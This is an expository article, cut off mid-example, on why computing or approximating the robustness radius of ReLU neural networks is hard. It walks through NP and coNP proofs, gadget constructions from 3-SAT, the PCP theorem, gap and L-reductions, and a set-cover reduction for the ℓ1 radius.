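# How hard it is to approximate the robustness radius of a neural network

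## The robustness radius and why computing it exactly is hard

The robustness radius of a classifier at a given input is the distance from that input to the nearest input that gets a different label. It measures the smallest change, whether from an adversary or from noise, that can alter the label. For neural networks this distance is often tiny. Researchers have known since 2013 that a network that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel it after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example.

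People who put neural networks into cars or aircraft would like to know a network's robustness radius, and they can compute it for small networks. For networks in general, nobody has an algorithm that always finds it in reasonable time, and there is good theoretical reason to think nobody ever will. The practical question is therefore how closely we can approximate it. Understanding why the exact problem is hard helps us see whether approximation is any easier.

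### Networks and distances

A ReLU network computes its output in layers. Each hidden unit outputs max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant called the bias. The unit is active when s is positive and inactive otherwise. The last layer gives one score per label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score, using a fixed rule for ties. When there are only two labels, the classification depends only on F, the rival label's score minus the score of x's label. An input y gets the rival label when F(y) > 0.

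Distance depends on the choice of norm. The ℓ1 norm of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. For an image, a bound on the ℓ∞ norm limits how much any one pixel can change, while a bound on the ℓ1 norm limits the total change. The ball of radius r around x is the set of inputs within distance r of x. It is a cube for ℓ∞, a diamond for ℓ1 and a round ball for ℓ2.

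Here is a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

F(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁) + 2·max(0, x₂) − 2

Say that an input is blue when F > 0 and red otherwise. The origin is red, since F(0, 0) = −2. Negative coordinates contribute nothing, so the shortest way to blue goes up, right or both, and in that quarter of the plane the border between the colours is the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2. How far away the border is depends on the norm:

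| Norm | Robustness radius at (0, 0) | Where the growing ball first touches the border |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | (2/3, 2/3) |
| ℓ2 | 2/√5 ≈ 0.894 | (0.4, 0.8) |
| ℓ1 | 1 | (0, 1) |

If we start from (−1, −1) instead, both hidden units are inactive and F equals −2 on the whole quarter of the plane around the point, so the slope of F is zero there and can't be used to find the direction of the border. The ℓ∞ radius is 5/3, and the ball again touches the border at (2/3, 2/3), where both units are active.

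A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces according to which units are active, and on each piece it is linear and easy to handle. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) therefore searches only the piece that contains x. The search is fast, but it can overestimate the radius, though never underestimate it, and at (−1, −1) it would find no adversarial example. An exact method has to consider the other pieces too, and there may be very many. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tests its method on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. Such a network has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, a number with 91 digits, though many of the combinations match no input.

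### One number, two descriptions

In the example, the point (2/3, 2/3) lies exactly on the border, where F = 0, so it is still red. Any point slightly beyond it is blue. Adversarial examples therefore come arbitrarily close to ℓ∞ distance 2/3 from the origin, but none lies at that distance. The "least distance" is strictly speaking an infimum, the largest number that no adversarial example's distance falls below. Bastani and colleagues define the radius that way. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, refer to the smallest r for which some y within distance r has F(y) > 0. No such smallest r exists because F is continuous, so a small enough step from any blue point towards x still lands on blue. If ties went to blue instead, (2/3, 2/3) would itself be an adversarial example and the infimum would be a minimum.

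The robustness radius can also be defined using safe radii, where a radius is safe if the ball of that radius around the input contains no adversarial example. Every radius below the infimum of the distances to adversarial examples is safe, and every radius above it is unsafe. This infimum is therefore also the supremum of the safe radii (both are infinite if the label never changes). If it is finite, it is either a safe radius or the distance to some adversarial example, but not both. When ties go to red, 2/3 is a safe radius and no adversarial example lies at distance 2/3. When ties go to blue, an adversarial example lies at distance 2/3, so 2/3 is not safe.

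The robustness radius is described both as the size of the largest safe ball and as the minimum distortion. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) uses the first description, defining resilience as the largest perturbation that a network still tolerates. Weng and colleagues use both within a few paragraphs. The choice doesn't affect the value, but it does affect what counts as a solution and whether that solution can be checked, which some reductions between problems depend on.

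### Two yes-or-no questions

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions. Given a network with rational weights, an input x, a norm and a radius r, there are two natural ones to ask.

- The existence question: is there an adversarial example within distance r of x?
- The safety question: is the ball of radius r around x free of adversarial examples?

The answers are always opposite. A verifier is a program that settles the safety question, or at least tries to prove that the answer is yes.

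Theorists classify such questions by how the number of steps needed to answer them grows with the length of the instance, which here is the number of bits needed to write down the weights, x and r. A question is in P if some algorithm answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length. A question is in NP if every instance with the answer yes has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, though finding the proof may be very hard. The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance is a formula made of clauses, each joining three literals by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true, and such an assignment serves as the proof.

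The class coNP is the counterpart of NP and contains the problems for which every instance with the answer *no* has a short proof. For example, deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is in coNP, because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is *no*. Nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that a formula is unsatisfiable.

A reduction from one question to another is a polynomial-time translation of instances that preserves the answer. A question is NP-hard if every question in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The terms coNP-hard and coNP-complete are defined the same way for coNP. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, reducing it to another question proves that question NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard question would put all of NP in P. Almost everyone in the field expects this to be impossible, but nobody has proved it.

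### A short proof that an adversarial example exists

The obvious proof that an adversarial example exists is the adversarial example. Run the network on it, look at the label, measure the distance. Katz and colleagues argued in just this way that their version of the existence question is in NP. (Theirs is a little more general: given linear constraints on the input and on the output, does some permitted input produce a permitted output?)

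In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) noticed a gap in the original argument. Inputs are real numbers, and the argument doesn't rule out a network whose only adversarial examples have too many digits to serve as a short proof.

They fix this with a different proof, a list that records whether each hidden unit is active, using one bit per unit. Once the list is fixed, the network can be described by linear conditions. An active unit's output equals its weighted sum, which must be at least 0, while an inactive unit's output is 0 and its sum must be at most 0. Restricting y to the ball of radius r around x adds more linear conditions. In the ℓ∞ norm, these are −r ≤ yᵢ − xᵢ ≤ r for each coordinate. In the ℓ1 norm, each coordinate gets a helper variable sᵢ with sᵢ ≥ yᵢ − xᵢ and sᵢ ≥ xᵢ − yᵢ, and the helpers must sum to at most r. The checker then maximises the rival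 score minus the score of x's own label under all these conditions, which is a linear program and so can be solved in polynomial time. If the maximum is positive, there is an adversarial example. Conversely, if there is an adversarial example, the list of units active at that point passes the check. With more than two labels, the proof must also include the rival label.

The missing bound follows as a by-product. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with polynomially many digits. So whenever a suitable input exists, a short one does too, and Katz and colleagues' conclusion was correct.

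*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) uses the same kind of certificate for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms and remarks that the argument fails for ℓ2, where the ball is round and the conditions are no longer linear. Linear programming then no longer applies, but squared Euclidean distance is a convex quadratic function and can be minimised under linear constraints in polynomial time. The list of active units is therefore a valid certificate for ℓ2 too.

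The argument also shows that all the hardness comes from choosing which units are active. If the number of hidden units is fixed in advance, one can try every list of active units and solve a linear program for each, and Sälzer and Lange note that the problem is then in P.

### Turning a formula into a network

The other half is to show that the choice can be as hard as 3-SAT. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives the cleanest construction. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network has one input z per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. An adversary may choose any real number, such as 0.5, so the network has to be built so that values other than 0 and 1 never help the adversary.

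For each variable, two pairs of hidden units compute

T(z) = 2·max(0, z − ½) − 2·max(0, z − 1)

N(z) = 2·max(0, ½ − z) − 2·max(0, −z)

T is the value of the variable and N is the value of its negation. T is 0 until z = ½, then rises to 1 at z = 1 and stays there, while N falls from 1 at z = 0 to 0 at z = ½. T and N are never both positive, so a variable can't be partly true and partly false at once. For each clause, let s be the sum of the values of its three literals. Another pair of units computes max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1), which is s capped at 1. The network's output M is the sum of these clause values.

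When every input is 0 or 1, M is the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies. To bound M for other inputs, we can round each coordinate to 1 if it is above ½ and to 0 otherwise. If the rounded assignment leaves a clause false, then all three of its literals had the value 0 before rounding, so the clause contributes 0 to M. Every other clause contributes at most 1, so M is at most the number of clauses that the rounded assignment satisfies. The maximum of M is therefore m if the formula is satisfiable and at most m − 1 if it is not.

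For example, suppose the formula is (a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c). At the input (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), the literal a has the value 0.8, "not c" has 0.6 and the other four have 0, so M = 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. The point rounds to (1, 0, 0), which satisfies both clauses and gives M = 2.

To get a classifier, compare M with the constant m − ½. In other words, let F = M − (m − ½), which is positive somewhere exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Wurm builds this two-label classifier to study planted backdoors, but it settles the radius question as well once one takes the centre of the cube, (½, …, ½), as the input x. All literals have the value 0 there, so M = 0 and F is negative. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around this point is the cube itself, and its corners are all the possible assignments. If the formula is satisfiable, some corner has F = ½ and is an adversarial example. If it is not, F is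 at most −½ everywhere and no adversarial example exists at any distance. So anyone who can answer the existence question for r = ½ can solve 3-SAT. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 the radius n/2 does the same job, since it reaches every corner. (The radius is below ½ in one case and infinite in the other, a contrast that matters again for approximation factors.)

### The original reduction and its repair

The first reduction of this kind, from Katz and colleagues, has the same outline, with small pieces of network for "or", "not" and "and", but it handles fractional inputs differently. For each input z in [0, 1], it adds a piece that computes max(0, ε − z) + max(0, z − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and requires the result to be between 0 and ε. This constraint was supposed to force z close to 0 or 1.

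Sälzer and Lange point out that this check does not exclude values between 0 and 1. At z = 2ε the result is 0, which is allowed, and every other z in [0, 1] passes too. If all the inputs are ½, each literal has the value ½, each clause adds up to 1.5, and the "or" piece marks every clause as satisfied. The reduction as first written would therefore classify every formula as satisfiable.

Sälzer and Lange give an easy fix, replacing the faulty piece with |z − ½| − ½, which two ReLU units can compute and which is zero only at z = 0 and z = 1. They add that the longer journal version of the *Reluplex* paper had already fixed this part, but not the proof of membership in NP.

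They then ask how simple a network can be and still be hard, and the answer is very simple. One hidden layer and one output are enough. Their function on the cube is

G(z) = Σ |zᵢ − ½| − Σ max(0, 1 − s)

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses, and s again adds up a clause's three literals, this time with plain z for a variable and 1 − z for its negation. The first sum is at most n/2 and reaches that value only at the corners. At a corner, the second sum vanishes only if every clause is true. So G reaches n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and the network needs just 2n + m hidden units.

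This carries over to the radius. Suppose that each clause has three different variables and that the formula is unsatisfiable. Moving a coordinate away from the nearest corner by δ lowers the first sum by δ and lowers the penalty of any one false clause by at most δ, so G is at most n/2 − 1 on the cube. A classifier that compares G with n/2 − ½, with x at the centre and ℓ∞ radius ½, is therefore a hard instance even with a single hidden layer.

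In a separate construction with more layers, Sälzer and Lange show that the existence question for general input and output constraints stays NP-hard even when every weight and bias must be zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number. This holds for any choice of the two nonzero numbers. These restrictions seem unlikely to exclude any useful class of networks.

### Which question is NP-complete

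Verifying that a network is robust means showing that it has no adversarial example, and this problem is coNP-complete. The literature usually calls verification NP-complete. Katz and colleagues write of neural networks that "verifying even simple properties about them is an NP-complete problem", Weng and colleagues open their abstract with a similar sentence, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) repeats the claim for robustness verification. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, or at least nobody has proved it. In their appendix, Katz and colleagues set out to prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether an input with certain properties *exists*. For robustness, that input is an adversarial example.

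Several papers state the complexity more carefully. Wurm's 2024 paper classifies a family of robustness problems and proves that deciding whether every input in the ball keeps its label is coNP-complete for the ℓ∞ norm, as is deciding whether two networks compute the same function. The hard instances in that proof have infinite radius, so the ball is the entire input space, but the cube construction above shows that the problem is no easier at radius ½. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) describes the coNP-complete question as the one that complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN certify. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) lists both an NP-complete existence question and a coNP-complete "for every input" question, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses "(co)NP-hard" to cover both.

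Deciding whether a ball contains an adversarial example takes the same running time as deciding whether it is safe, since an algorithm for one question answers the other if its output is flipped. The two questions differ in how easily their answers can be proved. An adversarial example is a short proof that a ball is unsafe, and it can be checked quickly. If every safe ball had a comparably short proof of safety, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists do not believe. So for some networks, even a verifier with unlimited time probably could not produce a reasonably short proof of safety.

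Weng and colleagues describe the usual way to find the radius, bisection, in which each answer to whether an adversarial example exists within some distance R halves the interval where the radius can lie. In the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, a finite radius is a fraction with polynomially many digits, so polynomially many questions determine it exactly. Conversely, anyone who knows the exact radius at the centre of the cube can immediately tell whether the formula used to build the network is satisfiable. A polynomial-time algorithm for the exact radius therefore exists if and only if P = NP.

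## How reductions carry hardness of approximation from one problem to another

An NP-hard problem may still be very easy to approximate. In the reduction that uses the network that counts satisfied clauses, with m = 10,000 clauses, an algorithm must distinguish a largest output of 10,000 from one of 9,999. An estimate that is off by 1% can't do that, so the reduction gives no reason to think that such an estimate is hard to compute.

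The formulas also make it difficult to prove that approximation is hard. Cook's theorem, the original proof that 3-SAT is NP-hard, encodes the run of an arbitrary NP computation as a formula. Trevisan (2004) points out in *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* that one can always easily find an assignment that makes all but one of such a formula's clauses true. Before 1990, essentially every NP-completeness proof for a graph problem started from these formulas, and its instances inherited the same weakness. A proof that approximation is hard needs a starting problem whose yes and no instances are far apart, and reductions that keep them apart.

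### Approximation factors, NPO and APX

An algorithm for a minimisation problem has approximation factor r if it always returns a solution whose value is at most r times the optimum. For a maximisation problem, the value must be at least the optimum divided by r. In both cases the factor is at least 1, and a factor of 1 means the algorithm is exact. Some texts invert the ratio for maximisation, so that it is at most 1. The factor may also grow with the size of the instance.

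The approximation factor depends on what is measured. *Tokenisation over Bounded Alphabets Is Hard* (Kastreva, Whittington and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from tokenisation, the splitting of text into the pieces that a language model reads. For a text of 1,000 characters, the best vocabulary might give 100 pieces and the one an algorithm finds might give 200. The algorithm's factor is then 200/100 = 2 if the goal is to minimise the number of pieces, but 900/800 = 1.125 if the goal is to maximise the number of symbols saved.

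Most of the theory concerns NPO, the class of optimisation problems that corresponds to NP. *Approximability preserving reductions* (Ausiello and Paschos, 2005) defines an NPO problem by its instances, the permitted solutions of each instance, a value for each solution, and a goal, which is to minimise or maximise that value. Solutions must have polynomial length, and a polynomial-time algorithm must be able to check whether a proposed solution is permitted and to compute its value. For example, Max-3SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a 3-SAT formula as possible, is in NPO because its solutions are truth assignments and a polynomial-time algorithm can count the clauses that an assignment satisfies.

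APX is the class of NPO problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate within some constant factor, such as 2 or 50. Some problems in APX have a polynomial-time approximation scheme, or PTAS, which gives a polynomial-time algorithm for every factor above 1, though the running time may grow quickly as the factor approaches 1. If P ≠ NP, some problems in APX have no PTAS, and some problems in NPO are not in APX.

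An algorithm might also return only an estimate of the optimum, without a solution. *Some optimal inapproximability results* (Håstad, 2002) defines approximation this way. For minimisation, the estimate V must lie between the optimum and r times the optimum. For maximisation, it must lie between the optimum divided by r and the optimum. Estimating is the easier task for an NPO problem, because an algorithm that finds a solution can also compute its value, so proving that even estimating is hard gives a stronger result.

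### Gap problems

A gap problem turns approximation into a yes-or-no question. Given two thresholds a < b, the task is to distinguish instances with optimum at most a from instances with optimum at least b. If the optimum lies strictly between them, the algorithm may output anything, as Erik Demaine notes in a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare.

Suppose that a minimisation problem has an algorithm with a factor c smaller than b/a. Run it and call its estimate V.

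- If the optimum is at most a, then V is at most c·a, which is less than b.
- If the optimum is at least b, then V is at least b.

Comparing V with b solves the gap problem. For maximisation, one compares V with a instead, because V is at most a in the first case and at least b/c > a in the second. If the gap problem is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm has a factor below b/a unless P = NP. The argument uses only V, so it also covers algorithms that output V without producing a solution.

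For a few problems, an ordinary reduction already gives a useful gap. It is NP-hard to decide whether a graph needs three colours or four, so no polynomial-time algorithm for colouring can have a factor below 4/3 unless P = NP. The gap is more extreme for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, when the distances may be arbitrary. Take any graph, set the distance between two cities to 1 if an edge joins them, and make every other distance enormous. With n cities, the best tour has length n if the graph has a cycle through all its vertices, and otherwise it is enormous. The gap was also extreme for the radius that was below ½ for a satisfiable formula and infinite for an unsatisfiable one. Ordinary reductions don't give a useful gap for most problems, and producing any gap for Max-3SAT required a new idea.

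### The PCP theorem

A normal proof can be wrong in a single line, so a checker has to read all of it. According to the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, every yes instance of an NP problem also has a proof, still of polynomial length, that a checker can test by reading a fixed number of bits at randomly chosen places. For an instance of length n, the checker needs only on the order of log n coin flips. If the answer is yes, some proof always passes the test, and if the answer is no, every purported proof fails at least half the time.

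Uriel Feige and colleagues discovered the link between such proofs and approximation in 1990. Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra, then Arora and four other colleagues, proved the theorem soon afterwards. In *How NP Got a New Definition*, Arora describes the theorem as a collective achievement. Irit Dinur found a much simpler proof in 2006.

Getting from the checker to a gap takes only a few steps, which Trevisan sets out:

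1. With so few coin flips there are only polynomially many outcomes, so one can list them all.
2. For each outcome, the checker reads some q bits of the proof and accepts or rejects. Treat the bits of the proof as variables. With some helper variables, at most q·2^q clauses of three literals express the condition for accepting.
3. Join the clauses for all the outcomes into one formula.

If the answer is yes, the good proof gives an assignment that satisfies every clause. If the answer is no, then under any assignment at least half of the outcomes reject, and each of these leaves at least one of its clauses false. So at least a fraction 1/(2q·2^q) of all clauses is false, which for q = 10 is one clause in 20,480. This gap is tiny, but it stays the same however long the formula gets, whereas the relative gap between m and m − 1 shrinks toward zero as m grows.

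Conversely, if every assignment to a no instance leaves at least a fixed fraction of clauses false, a checker can take an assignment as the proof and test a few random clauses. When the fraction is one eighth, testing six clauses catches a false proof more than half the time, since (7/8)⁶ is about 0.45, and requires reading at most 18 bits. The PCP theorem is therefore equivalent to the existence of an NP-hard gap for Max-3SAT.

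### The 7/8 gap for 3-SAT

The width of the gap is limited. If every clause has three different variables and each variable is set by a coin flip, a clause is false only when all three of its literals are false, which happens with probability 1/8. On average 7/8 of the clauses are true, so some assignment satisfies at least that many, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find one without randomness. This gives an approximation factor of 8/7, about 1.143.

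Håstad proved that, for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses. So no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor better than 7/8 unless P = NP. Earlier results had ruled out only factors above 93/94, then 65/66, then 77/80. For Håstad's formulas, the largest output of the network that counts satisfied clauses is either m, the number of clauses, or at most about 7m/8, so estimating it to within 1% is enough to tell the two cases apart.

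Raising the upper threshold in this result to "every clause" took extra work. Håstad also has an easier proof that starts from linear equations modulo 2 with three variables each. It is NP-hard to tell systems in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the equations from systems in which none satisfies more than ½ + ε. Four clauses can replace each equation, with all four true if the equation holds and exactly three true if it fails, so a half-satisfied system becomes a formula with 7/8 of its clauses true. This rules out the same factors for Max-3SAT, but the formulas built from the nearly satisfiable systems are only nearly satisfiable. This proof can't be strengthened to fully satisfiable formulas, because Gaussian elimination quickly finds a solution whenever all the equations can hold at once.

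In *The Hardness of Approximation*, Petrank defines the location of a gap as its upper threshold, expressed as a fraction of all the conditions, and argues that location 1 is the most valuable. A gap there shows that finding a good assignment is hard even for someone who knows that a perfect one exists. It also means that no finite factor is achievable for minimising the number of false clauses, because the optimum is either 0 or nearly m/8.

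### The logarithmic threshold for set cover

Other problems have gaps that grow with the size of the instance. An instance of set cover is a list of elements and a family of sets, and the task is to cover every element with as few of the sets as possible. The greedy algorithm repeatedly takes the set that covers the most elements not yet covered. Its approximation factor is at most 1 + ln k, where k is the size of the largest set. For a million elements, the factor is at most about 14.8.

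Feige showed in 1998 that one can't do noticeably better. No polynomial-time algorithm has a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows, unless every problem in NP can be solved in time n^O(log log n). This result assumes slightly more than P ≠ NP, because Feige's reduction takes slightly more than polynomial time. *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (Dinur and Steurer, 2013) removed the need for this stronger assumption by proving that, for every α > 0, it is NP-hard to approximate set cover within (1 − α) ln n. In that paper, n is the size of the whole instance, which is at least the number of elements, so the bound also holds when n counts only the elements.

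The large gap comes from repeating a small one. In a two-player game, a referee sends one question to each of two players who can't communicate, then checks whether their answers fit together. An NP problem can be encoded as such a game, so that the players can win every time if the answer is yes, but only some fraction of the time if it is no. When the referee asks k pairs of questions at once and requires every pair of answers to fit, the chance of winning a no instance falls exponentially with k. Dinur and Steurer proved that this still works when the chance of winning the original game is already small, which nobody had known before. They obtained games in which the players win either always or with probability at most 1/(log n)^c, for any constant c. According to *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021), this was the only result missing from Dana Moshkovitz's construction,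 which turns such games into set-cover instances.

The reduction runs in time n^O(1/α), so the exponent grows as α shrinks and the hardness result approaches the threshold. The running time is still polynomial for each fixed α, which is all that NP-hardness requires. Weng and colleagues chose to encode set cover in a ReLU network.

### Passing a gap on

A gap reduction can carry an NP-hard gap from one problem to another. It is a polynomial-time translation that sends instances with optimum at most a to instances with optimum at most a′, and instances with optimum at least b to instances with optimum at least b′. When one problem is a maximisation and the other a minimisation, the reduction may instead send low optima to high ones and high optima to low ones. Either way, the second problem is hard to approximate within any factor below b′/a′.

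Trevisan describes a classic reduction from a formula with m clauses of three literals to a graph with 3m vertices, one for each literal of each clause. Edges join the three vertices of each clause in a triangle, and also join every two vertices that stand for a variable and its negation. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. In this graph, it contains at most one vertex from each triangle and never two contradictory literals, so making its literals true satisfies a different clause for each vertex. Conversely, an assignment that satisfies t clauses gives an independent set of t vertices. The size of the largest independent set therefore equals the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied, and Håstad's gap of m against about 7m/8 carries over unchanged.

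The same graph gives a gap for vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few vertices as possible so that every edge has a chosen end. A set of vertices is independent exactly when the remaining vertices form a vertex cover, so the smallest cover has 3m − t vertices, where t is the size of the largest independent set. That is 2m if the formula is satisfiable, and at least about 17m/8 if at most about 7/8 of its clauses can be satisfied. The ratio shrinks from 8/7 to 17/16 because every cover needs at least 2m vertices, whatever the formula. Håstad gets a ratio of 7/6 for vertex cover with a better reduction.

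Repetition can also widen a gap. If a checker runs its test twice with fresh coin flips and accepts only if both runs accept, it accepts a false proof with probability at most 1/4 instead of 1/2. Enough repetitions rule out every constant-factor approximation for independent set in general graphs, while vertex cover has a simple factor-2 approximation algorithm, even though an exact algorithm for either problem solves the other.

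### L-reductions

Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the L-reduction (L for "linear") to compare problems in this way in *Optimization, approximation, and complexity classes* (1991), before anyone had a hard gap for Max-3SAT. They showed that if Max-3SAT has no PTAS, then many other problems have none either. The PCP theorem later supplied the premise.

An L-reduction from problem A to problem B consists of two polynomial-time maps and two positive constants, α and β. The map f turns an instance x of A into an instance f(x) of B. The map g takes any solution y of f(x), good or bad, and turns it into a solution g(y) of x. They must satisfy two conditions:

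1. opt(f(x)) ≤ α · opt(x)
2. |value of g(y) − opt(x)| ≤ β · |value of y − opt(f(x))|

The first condition ensures that the optimum of the new instance is at most a constant times that of the original. The second ensures that converting a solution of the new instance back into one for the original increases its distance from the optimum by at most a constant factor.

Together they control the relative error, which is the distance from the optimum divided by the optimum. Divide the second condition by opt(x). The first condition gives 1/opt(x) ≤ α/opt(f(x)), so

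relative error of g(y) ≤ β · |value of y − opt(f(x))| / opt(x) ≤ αβ · relative error of y.

For example, let α = 2 and β = 1, and suppose that opt(x) = 100 and opt(f(x)) = 200. If a solution y to f(x) has a 5% error, its value is 10 away from 200. The value of g(y) is then at most 10 away from 100, which is an error of at most 10%. If opt(f(x)) were 150, a 5% error in y would be 7.5, and g(y) would have an error of at most 7.5%.

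Demaine, Ma and colleagues (2014) show step by step in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* that, for two minimisation problems, a factor of 1 + δ for B gives a factor of at most 1 + αβδ for A. This holds however large δ is. If both problems are maximisations, the bound is useful only while αβ times the error is below 1, because every solution has an error of at most 100%. Small errors stay small in either case, so a PTAS for B gives a PTAS for A. Therefore, if A has no PTAS, neither does B.

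Without the first condition, a reduction can turn a small relative error into a large one. In a star, a graph with one centre joined to 1,000 leaves, the smallest vertex cover is the centre alone, and the largest independent set consists of all 1,000 leaves. An independent set of 990 leaves has an error of 1%, but the 11 vertices it leaves out form a vertex cover 11 times the size of the optimum. The second condition holds with β = 1, since both solutions miss their optimum by 10, but no constant α works for all stars. If the number of edges at each vertex is bounded, the two optima stay within a constant factor of each other (apart from trivial cases), and taking the complement of a solution is an L-reduction.

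Ausiello and Paschos work through a reduction from Max-3SAT to Max-2SAT, where clauses have at most two literals. Each original clause becomes ten clauses with one extra variable. If the original clause is true, the best setting of the extra variable satisfies seven of the ten, and if it is false, the best setting satisfies six. With m original clauses, the new optimum is therefore 6m plus the old one. The map g drops the extra variables, which gives β = 1. Some assignment always satisfies at least half the original clauses, so m is at most twice the old optimum. The new optimum is then at most 12 + 1 = 13 times the old one, which gives α = 13.

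Håstad's result rules out errors below 1/8 for Max-3SAT. Dividing by αβ = 13 rules out errors below 1/104, or about 1%, for Max-2SAT. We get a stronger bound by tracking the gap through the same ten clauses. The Max-2SAT optimum is 7m when the original formula is satisfiable and at most about 6.875m when at most about 7/8 of its clauses can be satisfied, which rules out errors below 1/56, or about 1.8%. The first bound is weaker because α and β have to cover the worst case over all formulas. Håstad uses a different set of clauses to rule out errors below 1/22.

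### Strict reductions

A strict reduction has the same two maps as an L-reduction but a simpler condition, which is that the factor of g(y) must be no worse than the factor of y. If y is within a factor of 3 of its optimum, so is g(y), and the same holds for any other factor, however large.

For example, suppose the vertices of a graph have whole-number weights that aren't too large, and we want a vertex cover of least total weight. Ausiello and Paschos replace each vertex of weight w with w copies, and join every copy of a vertex to every copy of its neighbours. Once we remove unnecessary vertices from a cover of the new graph, it contains either all the copies of a vertex or none of them. Its size then equals the weight of the corresponding cover of the original graph, so the factor-2 algorithm for the unweighted problem also works for the weighted one.

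The reduction to Max-2SAT is not strict. If a satisfiable formula has 100 clauses, the new optimum is 700. An assignment that satisfies 693 of the new clauses has an error of 1%, but it may satisfy only 93 of the original 100, an error of 7%. Conversely, some strict reductions are not L-reductions. If a reduction squares the value of every solution, a factor of 9 for the new problem becomes a factor of only 3 for the old one, but the new optimum can exceed any constant times the old one. When both problems have the same goal and α and β are both 1, an L-reduction is also strict.

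### What each tool requires

A gap reduction requires only bounds on the optimum on each side of the gap. It doesn't require finding a solution, checking it or translating it back, and the new problem doesn't even have to be in NPO. An L-reduction also needs a function g that turns every solution of the new instance into a solution of the old one, and its standard definition assumes that both problems are in NPO.

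A gap reduction may build its instance around one particular pair of thresholds, and Bougeret's *Getting negative approximabiliy results for your favorite problem* shows that such a reduction can rule out only approximation factors very close to 1. Suppose we start from the question whether a graph with n vertices has a vertex cover of size k, and the new instance has optimum at most n + k if it does and at least n + k + 1 if it doesn't. This rules out only factors below 1 + 1/(n + k). If instead the same new instance works for every k, its optimum is exactly n plus the size of the smallest cover. On graphs where n is at most a constant times that size, a PTAS for the new problem would then give good estimates of it, which is known to be impossible for suitable graphs unless P = NP. If we can also map solutions of the new instance back to vertex covers suitably, this becomes an L-reduction,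 which can also turn a good algorithm for the new problem into one for vertex cover.

Researchers often use both L-reductions and gap reductions. Kastreva and colleagues use an L-reduction to show that finding the best vocabulary has no PTAS unless P = NP, even for text with only two distinct characters, and a gap reduction to get an explicit approximation factor that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat.

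The tools also differ in the algorithms they rule out. An L-reduction by itself applies only to algorithms that return solutions, because g needs a solution as its input. Many programs that bound the robustness radius return only a number, without an adversarial example. If we pose the radius as a maximisation problem, a solution is a safe radius, which nobody knows how to check in polynomial time.

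## The set-cover reduction and its logarithmic factor

In 2018 Weng and colleagues used a gap reduction from set cover to show that the ℓ1 robustness radius is hard to approximate. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm has a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n on ReLU networks with n neurons. In their abstract they put the factor at 0.99 ln n, which is about 9.1 for n = 10,000. The theorem describes how the factor grows and doesn't promise a hard network of that particular size, but the number gives an idea of the scale. (A corollary about running times needs a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof.)

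The proof is short and elementary if we take the logarithmic threshold for set cover as given. Weng and colleagues start with a network that works only when every input is 0 or 1, then modify it to handle real-valued inputs.

### One input per set

Take a set-cover instance with n elements and d sets, and let k be the number of sets in the smallest cover. The network has one input uⱼ for each set, where 1 means that we take the set and 0 means that we leave it. It also has one hidden unit for each element. If sᵢ is the sum of the inputs of all the sets that contain element i, then

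vᵢ = 1 − max(0, 1 − sᵢ)

is sᵢ capped at 1. When the inputs are 0 or 1, vᵢ is 1 if we have covered element i and 0 if we haven't. The output is

F = max(0, v₁ + … + vₙ − (n − 1))

which is 1 if we have covered all n elements. A single missing element brings the sum down to n − 1 or less, and then F is 0.

Let x be the all-zeros input, where we take no sets and F = 0. The ℓ1 distance from x to any other 0/1 input is the number of sets taken, and F is positive exactly when those sets form a cover. The nearest adversarial example is therefore at distance k, the size of the smallest cover, so an algorithm that approximates the radius also approximates k with the same factor.

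### Why the Boolean network fails on real inputs

The robustness radius is defined over all real inputs, so an adversary can also take fractions of sets. Suppose the elements are 1, 2 and 3 and the sets are {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}. No single set covers all three elements, but any two do, so k = 2.

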